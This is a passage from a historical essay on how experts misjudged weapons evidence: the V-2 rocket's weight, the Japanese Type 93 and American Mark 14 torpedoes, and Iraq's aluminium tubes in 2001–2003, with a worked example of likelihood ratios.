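The American engineer Robert Goddard had launched a rocket burning petrol and liquid oxygen in 1926, and he published a paper on liquid-fuel rockets ten years later. But Crow's department had chosen cordite in the 1930s to avoid the complexity of liquid fuel, and few people in Britain had paid liquid-fuel rockets much attention since. Reflecting on this later, Jones wrote that when one side's experts have failed at something or never tried it, they find it hard to overcome the prejudice that "it is impossible or foolish" (quoted in Walker, 1967, *The Mare's Nest by David Irving*, a review in a CIA journal).

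### Why the correction took a year

One prisoner told the British that the fuel was alcohol, but he apparently did not mention liquid oxygen, and they had no particular reason to believe him over anyone else. Another prisoner, who had given reliable information on other subjects, described a 120-ton rocket with a warhead of 60 to 80 tons. In August 1943 Duncan Sandys thought that a range of 200 miles was possible if the Germans had found a new fuel with very high energy, but he still expected a rocket so large that its firing sites would need railways (*Extracts from the report by Duncan Sandys on German long-range rocket development*, 1943).

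Isaac Lubbock, a fuel expert at an oil company, pointed out the alternative. On a visit to the United States in the late summer of 1943, he saw a liquid fuel made of nitric acid and aniline and learned that a pump could feed such fuels into a rocket. British specialists had assumed that this would take heavy bottles of compressed air. Within days of his return, he sketched a liquid-fuel rocket with the outside dimensions of the objects at Peenemünde.

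Ten members of a committee of eleven now agreed that a single-stage rocket of that size could reach London. The eleventh, Crow, thought it would take several stages. Using Lubbock's idea, the ten calculated that such a rocket could carry up to 15 tons over 130 miles. They still did not recognise that the rocket was light. In early November, after meeting the scientists, the minister Sir Stafford Cripps reported that a rocket of 60 to 70 tons with a 10-ton warhead was not impossible.

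| Date | Source of the estimate | Total weight (tons) | Warhead (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April 1943 | War Office paper | 9.5 | 1.25 |
| 14 May 1943 | Sandys | 70 | up to 10 |
| 26 June 1943 | Jones | 40–80 | – |
| 28 June 1943 | Sandys | 60–100 | 2–8 (explosive only) |
| Autumn 1943 | Ten of eleven specialists | – | 1–5 at 200 miles, up to 15 at 130 miles |
| November 1943 | Cripps | 60–70 | 10 |
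| 16 July 1944 | Jones | – | 3–7 |
| 10 August 1944 | Jones | about 12 | about 1 |
| **True values** | | **12.5** | **just under 1** |

More evidence did not steadily improve the estimates. The photographs of June 1943 were the best evidence so far, but they made the wrong answer more convincing, because an object that large would be very heavy if it were full of cordite.

### A missed capability and a false alarm

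Cherwell thought a 60-ton rocket was absurd, so he concluded that there was no rocket. In October 1943 he still expected it to prove "a mare's nest". His opponents had good evidence that there was a rocket, so they accepted that it might weigh 60 tons. Both sides assumed that any such rocket would have to be about that heavy. Cherwell was right to reject the weight, but if the government had followed him, it would have missed a real weapon. Because it accepted the weight, it prepared for a 60-ton rocket that did not exist.

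Casualty estimates during the false alarm were very high. In February 1941 a 2.5-ton bomb had killed 80 people in a London suburb, and the Ministry of Home Security calculated from this that a 10-ton warhead might kill 600. It also estimated that one rocket an hour for 30 days could in theory kill 108,000 Londoners and seriously injure as many again. Officials expected the actual toll to be much lower, because craters would overlap and many people would leave, but they still expected at least five times the casualties of September 1940.

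By early autumn 1943, British officials had plans to move 100,000 people out of London and another 20,000 from Portsmouth, Gosport and Southampton. They stockpiled shelters and looked for projectors in northern France. Hunt recounts that in July 1944 the Home Secretary, Herbert Morrison, urged the War Cabinet to evacuate a million people.

The forecast works out at 150 deaths per rocket, but each rocket that hit London killed about five people. The warhead was a tenth of the assumed size, which does not fully explain a thirtyfold difference, so the forecasters must have been too pessimistic about other things as well. Their assumed rate of fire, 24 rockets a day, was less extreme, since the Germans planned to begin with 108 a day, according to *CROSSBOW* in The Army Air Forces in World War II.

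### Wreckage from Sweden and Poland

On 13 June 1944 a test rocket from Peenemünde went astray and landed near Malmö, in Sweden. Two British intelligence officers examined the remains and found signs that the rocket might use liquid oxygen. Until then the British had assumed it used hydrogen peroxide. According to *The Long-Range Rocket*, a later chapter of the same official history, the first parts reached England in mid-July, and engineers at Farnborough began reassembling the missile on 31 July.

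The Germans had meanwhile moved most of their test launches to Blizna, in Poland, where members of the Polish resistance collected rocket fragments close to the Germans. The local resistance leader cycled about 200 miles to a secret landing ground with as many pieces and documents as he could carry. The aircraft that came for him got stuck in the mud and took off on the fifth attempt. He reached Britain on 28 July but refused to tell British officers anything until he had reported to his own superior.

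As late as July, Jones estimated from craters that the warhead weighed 3 to 7 tons. Within a month, he had used the wreckage, the Polish information and documents captured in Normandy to conclude that the rocket weighed about 12 tons in total and its warhead about one. Some of the people who had made the earlier estimates disputed his figures, but the reconstruction at Farnborough soon confirmed them.

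The wreckage was decisive because it showed what was inside the rocket. Photographs showed only the outside, so specialists had to fill in the rest from experience. But a single specimen can mislead. The rocket that came down in Sweden carried special radio equipment, which led Jones and others to expect that the Germans would guide the V-2 from the ground, and the British later spent some effort trying to jam signals that the Germans seldom used.

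### "The Battle of London"

After finally assessing the rocket correctly, the government misjudged where it could be launched from. Allied armies were advancing quickly through France and Belgium, and on 6 September the Vice-Chiefs of Staff concluded that London need no longer expect rocket attacks. An intelligence officer at the headquarters of Britain's air defences pointed out that this conclusion did not fit the rocket's known range, since it could still reach London from the western Netherlands. On the evening of 7 September, Sandys announced that the Battle of London, meaning the flying-bomb attacks, was over, and he discounted the danger from rockets.

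At 6.40 p.m. on 8 September a rocket launched from The Hague hit Chiswick, in west London, and killed three people. For several weeks the government said that gas leaks had caused the explosions.

The last rocket fell on 27 March 1945. In all, 1,115 came down in Britain or just offshore. Hunt gives the toll as 2,754 dead and 6,523 injured. The worst strike in Britain, on New Cross Road in south London, killed 160 people. The death toll over nearly seven months was less than 3 per cent of what the ministry had thought possible in a single month.

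### Was the rocket worth building?

Cherwell's judgment was better than his "mare's nest" remark suggests. He was right to dismiss a 70-ton rocket as nonsense and to suspect that the Germans were working on a pilotless aircraft. This was the V-1 flying bomb, which began to hit London in June 1944, three months before the V-2. Churchill records in his war memoirs that in December 1943 Cherwell sent him a report on the likely date and intensity of the attack.

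Walker attributes Cherwell's scepticism about the rocket to jealousy of Sandys. The claim deserves some caution because it comes from a book by David Irving, whom an English judge later found to have distorted historical evidence. Cherwell's motives also have no bearing on whether his arguments were good.

His best argument was that the rocket would be a poor use of German resources. The V-2 carried about the same warhead as the V-1, which was much cheaper and quicker to make. Hunt reports that distilling a ton of alcohol took 30 tons of potatoes, so each launch used about 120 tons of potatoes in a country short of food. In the Blitz of 1940–41, German bombers dropped over 35,000 tons of bombs, roughly thirty times the weight of all the V-2 warheads that reached Britain. The programme also took labour and materials that could have gone into jet fighters and anti-aircraft missiles. Between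 15,000 and 25,000 slave workers died at the Mittelbau-Dora camp complex, where the Germans built the rocket. This was several times the number of people the V-2 killed in Britain.

The V-2 did not noticeably affect the outcome of the war, but it did bring Germany some benefit. The Allies could not shoot it down, and the effort to find and destroy German long-range weapons was a heavy burden on them. From May 1943 to March 1944, that effort took up nearly 40 per cent of their reconnaissance flights from Britain, though much of this was because of the V-1.

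Cherwell thought the rocket was a bad investment and wrongly inferred that the Germans would not build it. Hitler wanted a weapon of revenge and did not judge it by its cost per ton of explosive delivered. Walker recalls that Jones wrote in his last report on the rocket that British intelligence had had to enter a German fantasy world in which romance had replaced economy.

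## Two torpedoes that the US Navy misjudged

British specialists overestimated the weight of the V-2 because they had little experience of liquid fuel. In 1940 the Bureau of Ordnance, the US Navy department in charge of weapons, had faced a similar question about a Japanese torpedo. Its specialists called the weapon impossible, partly because their own attempt to build one had failed. In the same years the bureau trusted one of the Navy's own torpedoes, which ran too deep and often failed to explode.

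### The Japanese oxygen torpedo

A torpedo that burns fuel has to carry its own air. Air is about four-fifths nitrogen, which doesn't help the fuel burn and leaves a trail of bubbles. A tank of pure oxygen supplies nearly five times as much oxygen as the same tank of air, so the torpedo can go much further and leaves hardly any wake. But compressed oxygen explodes easily. Japanese engineers solved this by starting the engine on ordinary air and switching to oxygen gradually. Cox (2017) says in *H-008-3*, a US Navy history, that this work took from the early 1920s until 1935 and involved several accidental explosions.

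The result was the Type 93, which Americans later called the "Long Lance". The standard American destroyer torpedo, the Mark 15, was much inferior.

| | Type 93 | Mark 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Diameter | 24 inches | 21 inches |
| Explosive charge | 1,080 lb | about 500 lb before the war |
| Range at high speed | 12 nautical miles at 50 knots | 3 nautical miles at 46 knots |
| Range at lower speed | 22 nautical miles at 35 knots | 5 nautical miles at 34 knots |

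In 1940 a Japanese volunteer brought details of the Type 93 to the US naval attaché in Tokyo. The Office of Naval Intelligence passed them on and vouched for the source, but the Bureau of Ordnance dismissed them. U.S. Naval Institute's *The Solomons Campaign* (2009) quotes the historian Richard Aldrich's explanation that the Bureau could not conceive of the Japanese having mastered oxygen when neither the British nor the Americans had. The Bureau also thought compressed oxygen too dangerous to use.

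The Bureau had some reason to think so. *Torpedoes*, a chapter of its official history by Buford Rowland and William Boyd, describes the Navy's own oxygen torpedo, which first ran on a test range in 1931. The motor burned out, and the steering and depth mechanisms overheated and jammed. Researchers then turned to hydrogen peroxide, a liquid that releases oxygen as it breaks down. Before the war, a submarine torpedo converted to use it ran 16,500 yards at 46 knots, more than three times its normal range.

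The Navy therefore already knew that a richer supply of oxygen could give a torpedo a very long range. It did not know whether the Japanese had found a safe way to handle the gas, and its own failure was weak evidence that they had not. The Bureau could easily have told commanders that the report was unconfirmed but physically possible.

### The night battles of 1942

Allied ships first met the Type 93 torpedo in the Battle of the Java Sea in February 1942, when two Japanese cruisers used it to sink the Dutch cruisers De Ruyter and Java. In August it helped sink the American cruisers Quincy and Vincennes at Savo Island, off Guadalcanal. On 30 November, at Tassafaronga, Japanese destroyers sank the cruiser Northampton and crippled three others. According to the strategist Thomas Mahnken, the US Navy lost all but one of the major engagements of the Guadalcanal campaign, even though it had radar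 (Mahnken 2011, in *Asymmetric Warfare at Sea*).

The Japanese usually fired the Type 93 from 6 to 11 nautical miles away, while American ships used their own torpedoes within 5. Allied officers who thought they were out of range often concluded that a submarine or a mine had hit them. At 50 knots, a torpedo takes almost ten minutes to travel 8 nautical miles. A ship moving at 20 knots covers more than 3 nautical miles in that time, so even a modest change of course would make most shots miss. But a captain had little reason to change course if he believed no torpedo could reach him.

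The Bureau was not responsible for all of these losses. The Japanese had spent years practising night attacks, whereas the Americans had cut back realistic night training after seven destroyers ran aground in 1923. American destroyers also had instructions to open fire with guns and save their torpedoes for bigger ships. The Japanese launched their torpedoes before firing their guns, and aimed at the American gun flashes.

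By Cox's count, Type 93s sank seven US cruisers, nine destroyers and the abandoned carrier Hornet, killing more than 3,100 American sailors. The Navy did not recognise what the torpedo could do until it recovered intact examples in 1943.

### Mahnken's study of interwar intelligence

*Uncovering Ways of War* (Mahnken, 2002) uses formerly classified reports, many by military attachés, to examine what American military intelligence learned about Japan, Germany and Britain from 1918 to 1941. Its nine cases show a mixed record, according to a review of the book, *A Balanced View of Military Intelligence during the Interwar Years* (Forest, 2003). The attachés learned some of Germany's most closely held secrets but did not understand its air doctrine or its missiles. Reports on German and British forces helped shape American tank units, and observation of Japanese landings in China influenced the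 design of American landing craft. Mahnken thought this respectable for services with so little money and staff, though historians have usually described American military intelligence between the wars as ineffective.

He also proposed three hypotheses about which innovations intelligence services recognise:

- They are more inclined to monitor established weapons than to search for new ones.
- They are more likely to notice small improvements to weapons that have proved themselves in war than technology and methods that nobody has used in combat.
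- They recognise innovation more easily in fields that their own armed forces are exploring than in fields those forces have ignored or rejected.

The Type 93 offers little support for the idea that services neglect new weapons. Torpedoes were an established weapon, and naval intelligence had received the report, although only because the source had volunteered. The hypothesis about small improvements is hard to test here, because the Type 93 was both an improved version of a proven weapon and the first successful use of an untried kind of engine. Mahnken's point about rejected fields fits best, since the Navy had tried pure oxygen and abandoned it. Even so, the Navy was still working on long-range torpedoes, which should have made it easier to recognise one.

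Mahnken's three hypotheses are all about intelligence services, but the Office of Naval Intelligence assessed the Type 93 torpedo correctly, and it was the engineers who received its report who misjudged the weapon. This supports his favourable verdict on the intelligence officers, but it also means that his hypotheses have to apply to the technical experts who read their reports.

The Bureau's low opinion of Japanese engineering may explain its mistake as much as its experience with oxygen does. American observers made the same mistake about aircraft. From Balloons to Drones' *Blinded by the Rising Sun?* says they ignored evidence of Japanese innovation or explained it away. But British specialists misjudged the V-2 in much the same way, though few of them can have doubted that Germans were good engineers.

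### The Mark 14 and its secret exploder

The Navy also misjudged its own main submarine torpedo, the Mark 14, which it rated too highly. The Bureau's Naval Torpedo Station at Newport, Rhode Island, had held a monopoly on developing and making American torpedoes since 1923. Its most prized invention was the Mark 6 exploder, which was meant to detect the magnetic disturbance around a steel ship and set off the warhead under the keel, where warships had no armour. If the torpedo struck the hull instead, a mechanical contact device was supposed to fire the warhead.

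On 8 May 1926 a torpedo with the new magnetic exploder sank an old submarine. *Torpedoes* says this was the first shot. The Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* reports two shots that year, one of which passed under the target without exploding. The Navy did not test the exploder live against a ship again before the war. The exploder was so secret that submarines carried a dummy version, and the Bureau began issuing the real one, in small numbers, only in the summer of 1941.

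The Navy was also short of money. A torpedo cost about $10,000, roughly as much as a fighter aircraft without its engine, and the Navy did not want to destroy one in a test. F. J. Milford estimates in a history for the Naval Submarine League that the Navy fired more live torpedoes at enemy ships in December 1941 than it had fired for all purposes in its previous history.

Submarine captains soon reported failures like these:

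| Date | Submarine | Torpedoes fired | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 December 1941 | Sargo | 12 | No hits |
| January 1942 | Seadragon | 8 | One hit |
| 9 April 1943 | Tunny | 10, at three aircraft carriers | Seven exploded too early |
| 24 July 1943 | Tinosa | 15 | At least 12 claimed hits, two explosions |
| Summer 1943 | Haddock | 11, at a tanker it had already damaged | No explosions |

### Running too deep

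The Mark 14 controlled its depth by measuring water pressure. Designers had moved the depth gear towards the tail, where water flowing past a fast torpedo lowers the pressure on its hull. The gear therefore registered too shallow a depth and steered the torpedo down.

The size of the error depends on the torpedo's speed. The pressure effects of the flow are proportional to the weight of a column of water with height

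**h = v² ÷ 2g**

where *v* is the speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 46 knots the column is about 90 feet high. A pressure reading that is too low by only a tenth of this would make a torpedo run nine feet too deep.

Newport checked the depth with a recorder that also measured pressure. It sat at a point on the test head where the pressure was too low by almost the same amount, so the two instruments agreed and the engineers thought the torpedo was running at the right depth. Tests of the recorder in a tank of still water missed the error, which arose only when the torpedo was moving. Newport occasionally fired torpedoes through nets, which measured the depth directly, but the nets drifted in the current. When the nets and the recorder disagreed, the engineers believed the recorder.

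The test heads were also lighter than the later warheads, which made torpedoes run deeper in war than in practice. In fleet exercises, crews set torpedoes to pass under the target to avoid damage, and nobody measured how far under they went. In 1938 half the torpedoes in a destroyer exercise off California malfunctioned. Many came up from 90 feet of water with mud on their noses, but the Bureau's investigator paid more attention to signs of poor maintenance.

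In October 1941 Newport's own tests suggested that the Mark 14 ran four feet too deep, but submarine commanders did not hear about this until the following spring. On 20 June 1942 submariners under Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded American submarines in the south-west Pacific, fired torpedoes through fishing nets in an Australian bay and found that they ran about 11 feet too deep. The Bureau criticised their method, but it looked again after Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, intervened. On 1 August it told the fleet that the Mark 14 ran 10 feet too deep.

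Before Lockwood's tests, submarines in the Pacific had fired more than 800 torpedoes, worth about $8 million, with very little to show for them.

### Exploding too early

Once captains could allow for the depth error, they found that many torpedoes exploded before reaching the target. A coil in the exploder sensed changes in the horizontal part of the Earth's magnetic field. Near Newport the field slopes steeply, and the sharpest change comes close to the ship's keel. Nearer the equator, where the field is flatter, the sharpest change can come some distance from the ship, so a torpedo could explode up to 50 feet short. Newport had done most of its testing at one magnetic latitude.

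Deep running had hidden this fault, because a torpedo far below a ship might not pass through enough of the magnetic disturbance to set off the exploder. The magnetic exploder had also hidden some of the deep running, because torpedoes aimed at a ship's side sometimes passed underneath and damaged it anyway.

Submariners thought about 10 per cent of their torpedoes exploded early, but the Bureau put the figure at no more than 2 per cent. An early explosion could look like a hit through a periscope. Lockwood, who by 1943 commanded the submarines based at Pearl Harbor, had better evidence from decoded Japanese radio messages that described premature explosions. On 24 June, Admiral Chester Nimitz, the commander of the Pacific Fleet, ordered crews to disable the magnetic feature. Many captains had already been switching it off once they were out of sight of land, according to NavWeaps, a reference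 site on naval weapons.

Rear Admiral Ralph Christie, who had helped develop the exploder and now commanded submarines in the south-west Pacific, kept using it for several more months. He feared that if he gave it up too, nobody would fix it during the war.

### Hitting without exploding

With the magnetic feature off, the warhead depended on the contact device, which also failed. On impact, a spring was supposed to drive the firing pin into a detonator. The pin moved at right angles to the torpedo's path, so the violent stop of a direct hit pressed it sideways against its guides and could bend them. The device had worked in a 33.5-knot torpedo, but at 46.3 knots the forces were almost twice as large. Glancing hits were gentler, so they were more likely than direct hits to set off the warhead.

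The clearest evidence came on 24 July 1943, when Lieutenant Commander Dan Daspit of the submarine Tinosa attacked one of Japan's largest tankers. As the Submarine Force Museum recounts, two of his first four torpedoes exploded and stopped the ship. He then fired at it repeatedly from close range and saw or heard one hit after another, but none of these torpedoes exploded. He saw one strike the ship and leap out of the water. Daspit kept his last torpedo and took it back to Pearl Harbor, where inspectors found nothing wrong with it.

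Lockwood's staff then fired three torpedoes at a Hawaiian cliff, and one failed to explode. Taking apart the dud was risky but revealed the bent guides. The submariners also dropped warheads filled with inert material onto steel plates, which confirmed that head-on impacts jammed the firing pin. The Bureau reached the same conclusion by firing at armour plates in Chesapeake Bay. While engineers worked on a fix, captains aimed for oblique hits. By September a lighter pin had largely solved the problem.

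### Why the Bureau blamed the crews

The Bureau's suspicion of submarine captains had some basis. Some captains reported hits with more than 60 per cent of their torpedoes and others with less than 10 per cent, though they used the same equipment in the same theatre. About 40 per cent of attacks took place at periscope depth between 7 p.m. and 6 a.m., when it was hard to judge a target's course or see what had happened.

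The fleet's own statistics also made the torpedo look reliable. In mid-1943 Lockwood's command reported only nine contact-exploder failures in more than 1,800 shots, but Tinosa alone had at least ten in one morning. *Torpedoes* admits that the official reports were wrong, but points out that the Bureau had received them from the fleet. Captains could easily mistake a dud for a miss or an early explosion for a hit. Some who had secretly disabled the magnetic exploder also exaggerated the size of their targets to explain why they had used so many torpedoes.

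According to the Bureau, the Mark 14 was getting better results than British or German torpedoes, even with its faults. Once repaired, it stayed in service until 1980. The Bureau was right that the basic design was good, but it used this to justify doubting specific complaints that were correct.

### Who ran the tests

Newport designed the torpedo, built most of the early stock, chose the tests and certified the results, and the Bureau relied on its word. A regulator takes a similar risk when it lets a manufacturer certify its own product. The Navy's arrangement could fail without any dishonesty at Newport. The engineers overlooked the same effect in the depth gear and in the recorder that checked it, so more tests with that recorder would only have made them more confident. The submariners knew less about torpedo design, but they measured depth by the hole a torpedo left in a fishing net,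 a method that did not depend on Newport's assumptions.

The Bureau had let one outsider examine the exploder before the war. In 1939, after Newport reported unexplained early explosions, a physicist and his assistants spent about a week there. They found four causes, and the physicist told the Bureau that the engineers were not testing the exploder properly. The Bureau ordered corrections, but they were inadequate, and nobody checked them by sinking another ship. After that, no one tested the whole weapon independently until crews used it in battle.

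Newport's isolation cannot fully explain the failures, because German torpedoes had nearly the same three faults and the German navy's shore establishment was also slow to accept them. The Germans court-martialled four senior officers. In the United States, Admiral William Blandy, the head of the Bureau, severely reprimanded Newport in 1943 and ordered that no torpedo device become standard until it had passed tests in conditions as close as possible to battle. His order did not require anyone outside the Bureau to run the tests.

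## Iraq's aluminium tubes: a false alarm

In early 2001 American intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of a very strong aluminium alloy. Most of the agencies decided the tubes were parts for machines that enrich uranium, and by late 2002 the tubes had become their main evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. But Iraq wanted them for artillery rockets. The Americans could measure and test the tubes themselves, whereas British specialists had judged the V-2 from photographs of its outside.

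Iraq ordered the tubes from a Chinese manufacturer through middlemen in Jordan and Australia, for about $15 each. *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* (Albright, 2003) reports that a first container of about 2,000 tubes left Hong Kong in May 2001 and that Jordan seized it on arrival. David Albright had worked with the UN's nuclear inspectors in the 1990s. He was a party to the dispute, having publicly criticised the government's claims in 2002, and he relies heavily on unnamed officials. However, two official inquiries later agreed with him that the tubes suited rockets.

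### Rotor or rocket

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at very high speed in a closed tube called a rotor. The heavier atoms move towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs. One centrifuge enriches very little uranium, so a weapons programme needs thousands. The rotor must be strong enough not to fly apart. The body of a solid-fuel rocket must be strong too, to hold the pressure inside it.

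Albright compared the tubes with Iraq's 81 mm rocket and with several centrifuges. These included the Beams and Zippe centrifuges, which were American and Soviet designs from the 1940s and 1950s, and a carbon-fibre centrifuge that Iraq had built with German help before the 1991 Gulf War.

| | Length (mm) | Inner diameter (mm) | Wall (mm) | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tubes Iraq ordered** | 900 | 74.4 | 3.3 | 7075-T6 aluminium |
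| **Iraqi 81 mm rocket** | 868, cut from 900 | 74.4 | 3.3 | 7075-T6 aluminium |
| **Zippe rotors** | 280 to under 500 | 68–98 | about 1 | aluminium alloy |
| **Beams rotor** | 1,016 | 78 | 6.4 | weaker aluminium alloy |
| **Iraqi carbon-fibre rotor** | 614 | 146 | 1 | carbon fibre |

The tubes matched the rocket exactly. Iraq had copied the rocket from an Italian model, the Medusa, and in the 1980s it had bought 160,000 tubes of the same size and alloy. Iraq stored them outdoors, where many corroded. When it restarted production around 2000, it needed more tubes. It later raised its order to 114,000.

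To make a Zippe rotor, Iraq would have had to cut each tube to less than half its length and shave off more than two-thirds of the wall's thickness. The tubes also had an anodised coating, which protects a rocket from corrosion but is unnecessary in a centrifuge.

The best argument that the tubes were not for rockets was that Iraq specified tight tolerances, allowing only small deviations from the stated dimensions. Later orders tightened some of them further. The CIA thought this was too much precision for a cheap rocket. But centrifuges would not have benefited from it either, because the Iraqis would have had to machine the tube walls again.

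### Who judged the tubes

The CIA's case came largely from one analyst, known in the press as Joe, who had worked on an American centrifuge programme until its cancellation in 1985. In June 2001 the CIA claimed that the tubes matched a Zippe centrifuge. *Technical Difficulties* (Levi, 2004) points out that they matched none of Zippe's designs. American analysts later argued that the tubes' diameter resembled Zippe's designs, while their length and thickness resembled Beams's. Levi compares this to concluding that something must be human because it has the weight of a child and the height of an adult.

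The CIA also had a better argument. Iraq had built its advanced centrifuges with a lot of foreign help, so it might now settle for a poor design that it could make alone.

The Energy Department, which runs the American nuclear laboratories, had the government's main centrifuge specialists. They agreed that Iraq could turn the tubes into rotors but thought it very unlikely to try, because the carbon-fibre centrifuge it already knew how to build was four to five times as productive. The Department of Energy's *Iraq* (2002), an intelligence note of 13 September, also reports that the Iraqis tested such tubes under internal pressure, as a rocket maker would, whereas a centrifuge maker would normally spin them.

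The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's recognised authority on conventional weapons, judged the tubes a poor choice for rockets. It had compared them with two American rockets of different dimensions. Its two main rocket analysts did not know the Iraqi rocket's dimensions, although the Energy Department had published them in August 2001. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a presidential inquiry that reported in 2005, notes that at least fourteen countries had made rockets from the same alloy.

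The State Department's intelligence bureau accepted the Energy Department's view. So did the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, who had seen thousands of identical tubes in Iraq in the 1990s. Some of its experts had built aluminium Zippe-type centrifuges, while Joe had never built one. According to Albright, they explained their objections to Joe in July 2001, and he then reported back that they agreed with him.

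### Tests that could not settle the question

The CIA asked the Energy Department's Oak Ridge laboratory whether the tubes were wide enough to enrich uranium. Oak Ridge found that they would work, but badly. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year.

The CIA also hired a contractor to see whether the tubes were strong enough. The contractor reported spinning one at 60,000 revolutions per minute. In January 2003 further tests seemed to show that the tubes were too weak, but the CIA objected that the test equipment might have failed instead. The contractor then issued a correction, which the CIA took as proof that the tubes could withstand 90,000 revolutions per minute, but the Energy Department was not convinced. At 90,000 revolutions per minute, the wall of an 81 mm tube moves at about 380 metres per second.

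Levi reports that Senate investigators asked the CIA's centrifuge expert why he had left the Energy Department out of one analysis. He answered that the CIA had paid for the testing, and added, "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove".

Even a perfectly run spin test could not have shown what the tubes were for, because it measured strength, which both rotors and rockets need. The tubes Iraq had bought for rockets in the 1980s would presumably have passed it too.

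A comparison with the Medusa would have been much more informative. A CIA officer suggested obtaining its exact specifications, but in early September 2002 the agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. It did not get the specifications until well after the invasion of Iraq.

### The October estimate

In October 2002 the agencies set out their joint view in the National Intelligence Estimate *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*. Most of them saw Iraq's pursuit of the tubes, together with its attempts to buy magnets and machine tools, as "compelling evidence" that Iraq was reviving uranium enrichment. Albright says that roughly ten agencies each had one vote, and that those without centrifuge expertise far outnumbered those with it. The director of central intelligence could have referred the question to a standing committee of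 nuclear experts, but did not.

The Energy Department's dissent appeared in the summary as one sentence in brackets. The State Department's bureau had two paragraphs at the end of the summary and more in an annex on page 84. The summary also recorded that *all* agencies agreed that about 25,000 centrifuges based on such tubes could make enough uranium for two bombs a year. That was true, but it could easily make the specialists seem less divided than they were.

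The Energy Department weakened its dissent on the tubes by agreeing that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme. It relied partly on reports that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger, which turned out to rest on forged documents. Its representative later told the WMD Commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say Iraq was not reviving the programme. Only the State Department's bureau dissented on both points.

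According to the National Journal (2006), a one-page summary President Bush received that October mentioned both departments' dissenting view that the tubes were for conventional weapons.

Officials had already sounded much more certain in public. On 8 September Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said on television that the tubes were "really only suited for nuclear weapons programs". The public version of the October estimate mentioned that some specialists disagreed.

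On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, told the UN Security Council that most American experts thought the tubes were for centrifuges. Most agencies did think so, but Albright says that nearly all the centrifuge specialists who had examined the case disagreed. Powell acknowledged that "other experts, and the Iraqis themselves" believed the tubes were for rockets. This wording offended some of the government's own scientists.

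The IAEA reported on 7 March that it had found no evidence that the tubes were for anything other than rockets. The invasion began less than two weeks later. The tubes were only one of several reasons given for it, so nobody can say whether a correct assessment would have prevented the war.

### The inquiries of 2004 and 2005

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for the weapons, concluded that Iraq had ended its enrichment work in 1991 and wanted the tubes for rockets. It also found that the tolerances were tight because the rockets were inaccurate and engineers, under pressure from a demanding boss, hoped tighter specifications would help. Some evidence did not fit neatly. For example, Iraq was accepting cruder home-made tubes for the same rockets just before the war.

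In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee found that the information available to the agencies had indicated a rocket programme "and not a nuclear program", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. The WMD Commission, under former senator Charles Robb and the judge Laurence Silberman, agreed the following year, finding that the agencies had enough information to judge the tubes correctly but had analysed it badly. It considered the centrifuge question more finely balanced than the rocket question, on which the Army's specialists had been "completely wrong".

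The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' conclusions, and the analysts all denied that it had. Albright is more suspicious, because senior officials had announced their view of the tubes before the agencies voted. The Energy Department's reluctance to contradict the prevailing view before the war suggests that analysts could feel some pressure without anyone giving them an order.

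### What "could be used" was worth

In November 2001, the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Iraq* (2001) warned that Iraq was buying tubes it "could use" for centrifuge rotors. Every agency eventually agreed that the tubes could be used this way. According to the WMD Commission, this agreement led many analysts to treat the tubes as evidence that Iraq *was* reviving its nuclear programme.

But evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely:

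**likelihood ratio = chance of the evidence if the tubes are for centrifuges ÷ chance of the evidence if they are for rockets**

Multiplying the odds one started with by this ratio gives the new odds. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose an analyst starts with a 50 per cent belief that the tubes are for centrifuges, or odds of 1 to 1. He then learns that they are strong enough to serve as rotors. Tubes for centrifuges would certainly be that strong, but there is a 90 per cent chance that tubes for rockets would be too, because rockets also need strong tubes. The finding therefore multiplies his odds by 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1, which raises his belief only to 53 per cent.

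Next he learns that the tubes have exactly the dimensions of an Iraqi rocket. He puts the chance of this at 90 per cent if the tubes are for rockets and 3 per cent if they are for centrifuges. The ratio is 1 to 30, so his belief that they are for centrifuges falls to 4 per cent.

If he worries that Iraq chose the dimensions as a disguise, he might raise the 3 per cent to 30, and he would then end at 27 per cent. The match would be weaker evidence for rockets, but it would still point towards them unless a centrifuge buyer were *more* likely than a rocket buyer to order rocket-sized tubes. The Army's analysts nevertheless called Iraq's explanation "a poorly disguised cover story" and took it as a sign that Iraq had something to hide.

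### The surprise of 1991

The analysts had good reason to be suspicious. In November 1990 the agencies had judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they discovered that Iraq had hidden a large programme and had been much closer to a bomb than almost anyone expected. Iraq then obstructed inspectors for years, and inspections stopped in 1998. The CIA also believed that the Energy Department had underestimated Iraq before 1991 and was doing so again.

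In the invented example, this history justifies a higher starting belief:

| | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| The tubes could serve as rotors | 53% | 82% |
| They also match the rocket, and a disguise is unlikely | 4% | 13% |
| They also match the rocket, and a disguise is plausible | 27% | 60% |

An analyst who had learned from 1991 might therefore reasonably have stayed more worried than not. But the tubes would have lowered his belief from 80 per cent to 60, so he could not have called them compelling evidence for centrifuges. The WMD Commission also accepted that suspecting Iraq was reasonable, but it criticised the analysts for becoming so sure that they demanded proof that Iraq did *not* have the weapons.

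The United States could also be cautious without believing that the tubes were for centrifuges. UN rules barred Iraq from importing them secretly for any purpose, so American officials could stop the shipment and still tell their leaders that the tubes were probably for rockets.

### Choosing between experts

A president or secretary of state cannot be expected to know how thick a centrifuge wall should be. The CIA's side looked well qualified, with a centrifuge engineer and the Army, the national authority on rockets. It took more knowledge to see that the engineer had worked on a different kind of centrifuge and that the Army had not looked up the Iraqi rocket. The Army's view made the CIA more confident in its own, although one expert told Albright he doubted the CIA had given the Army complete information.

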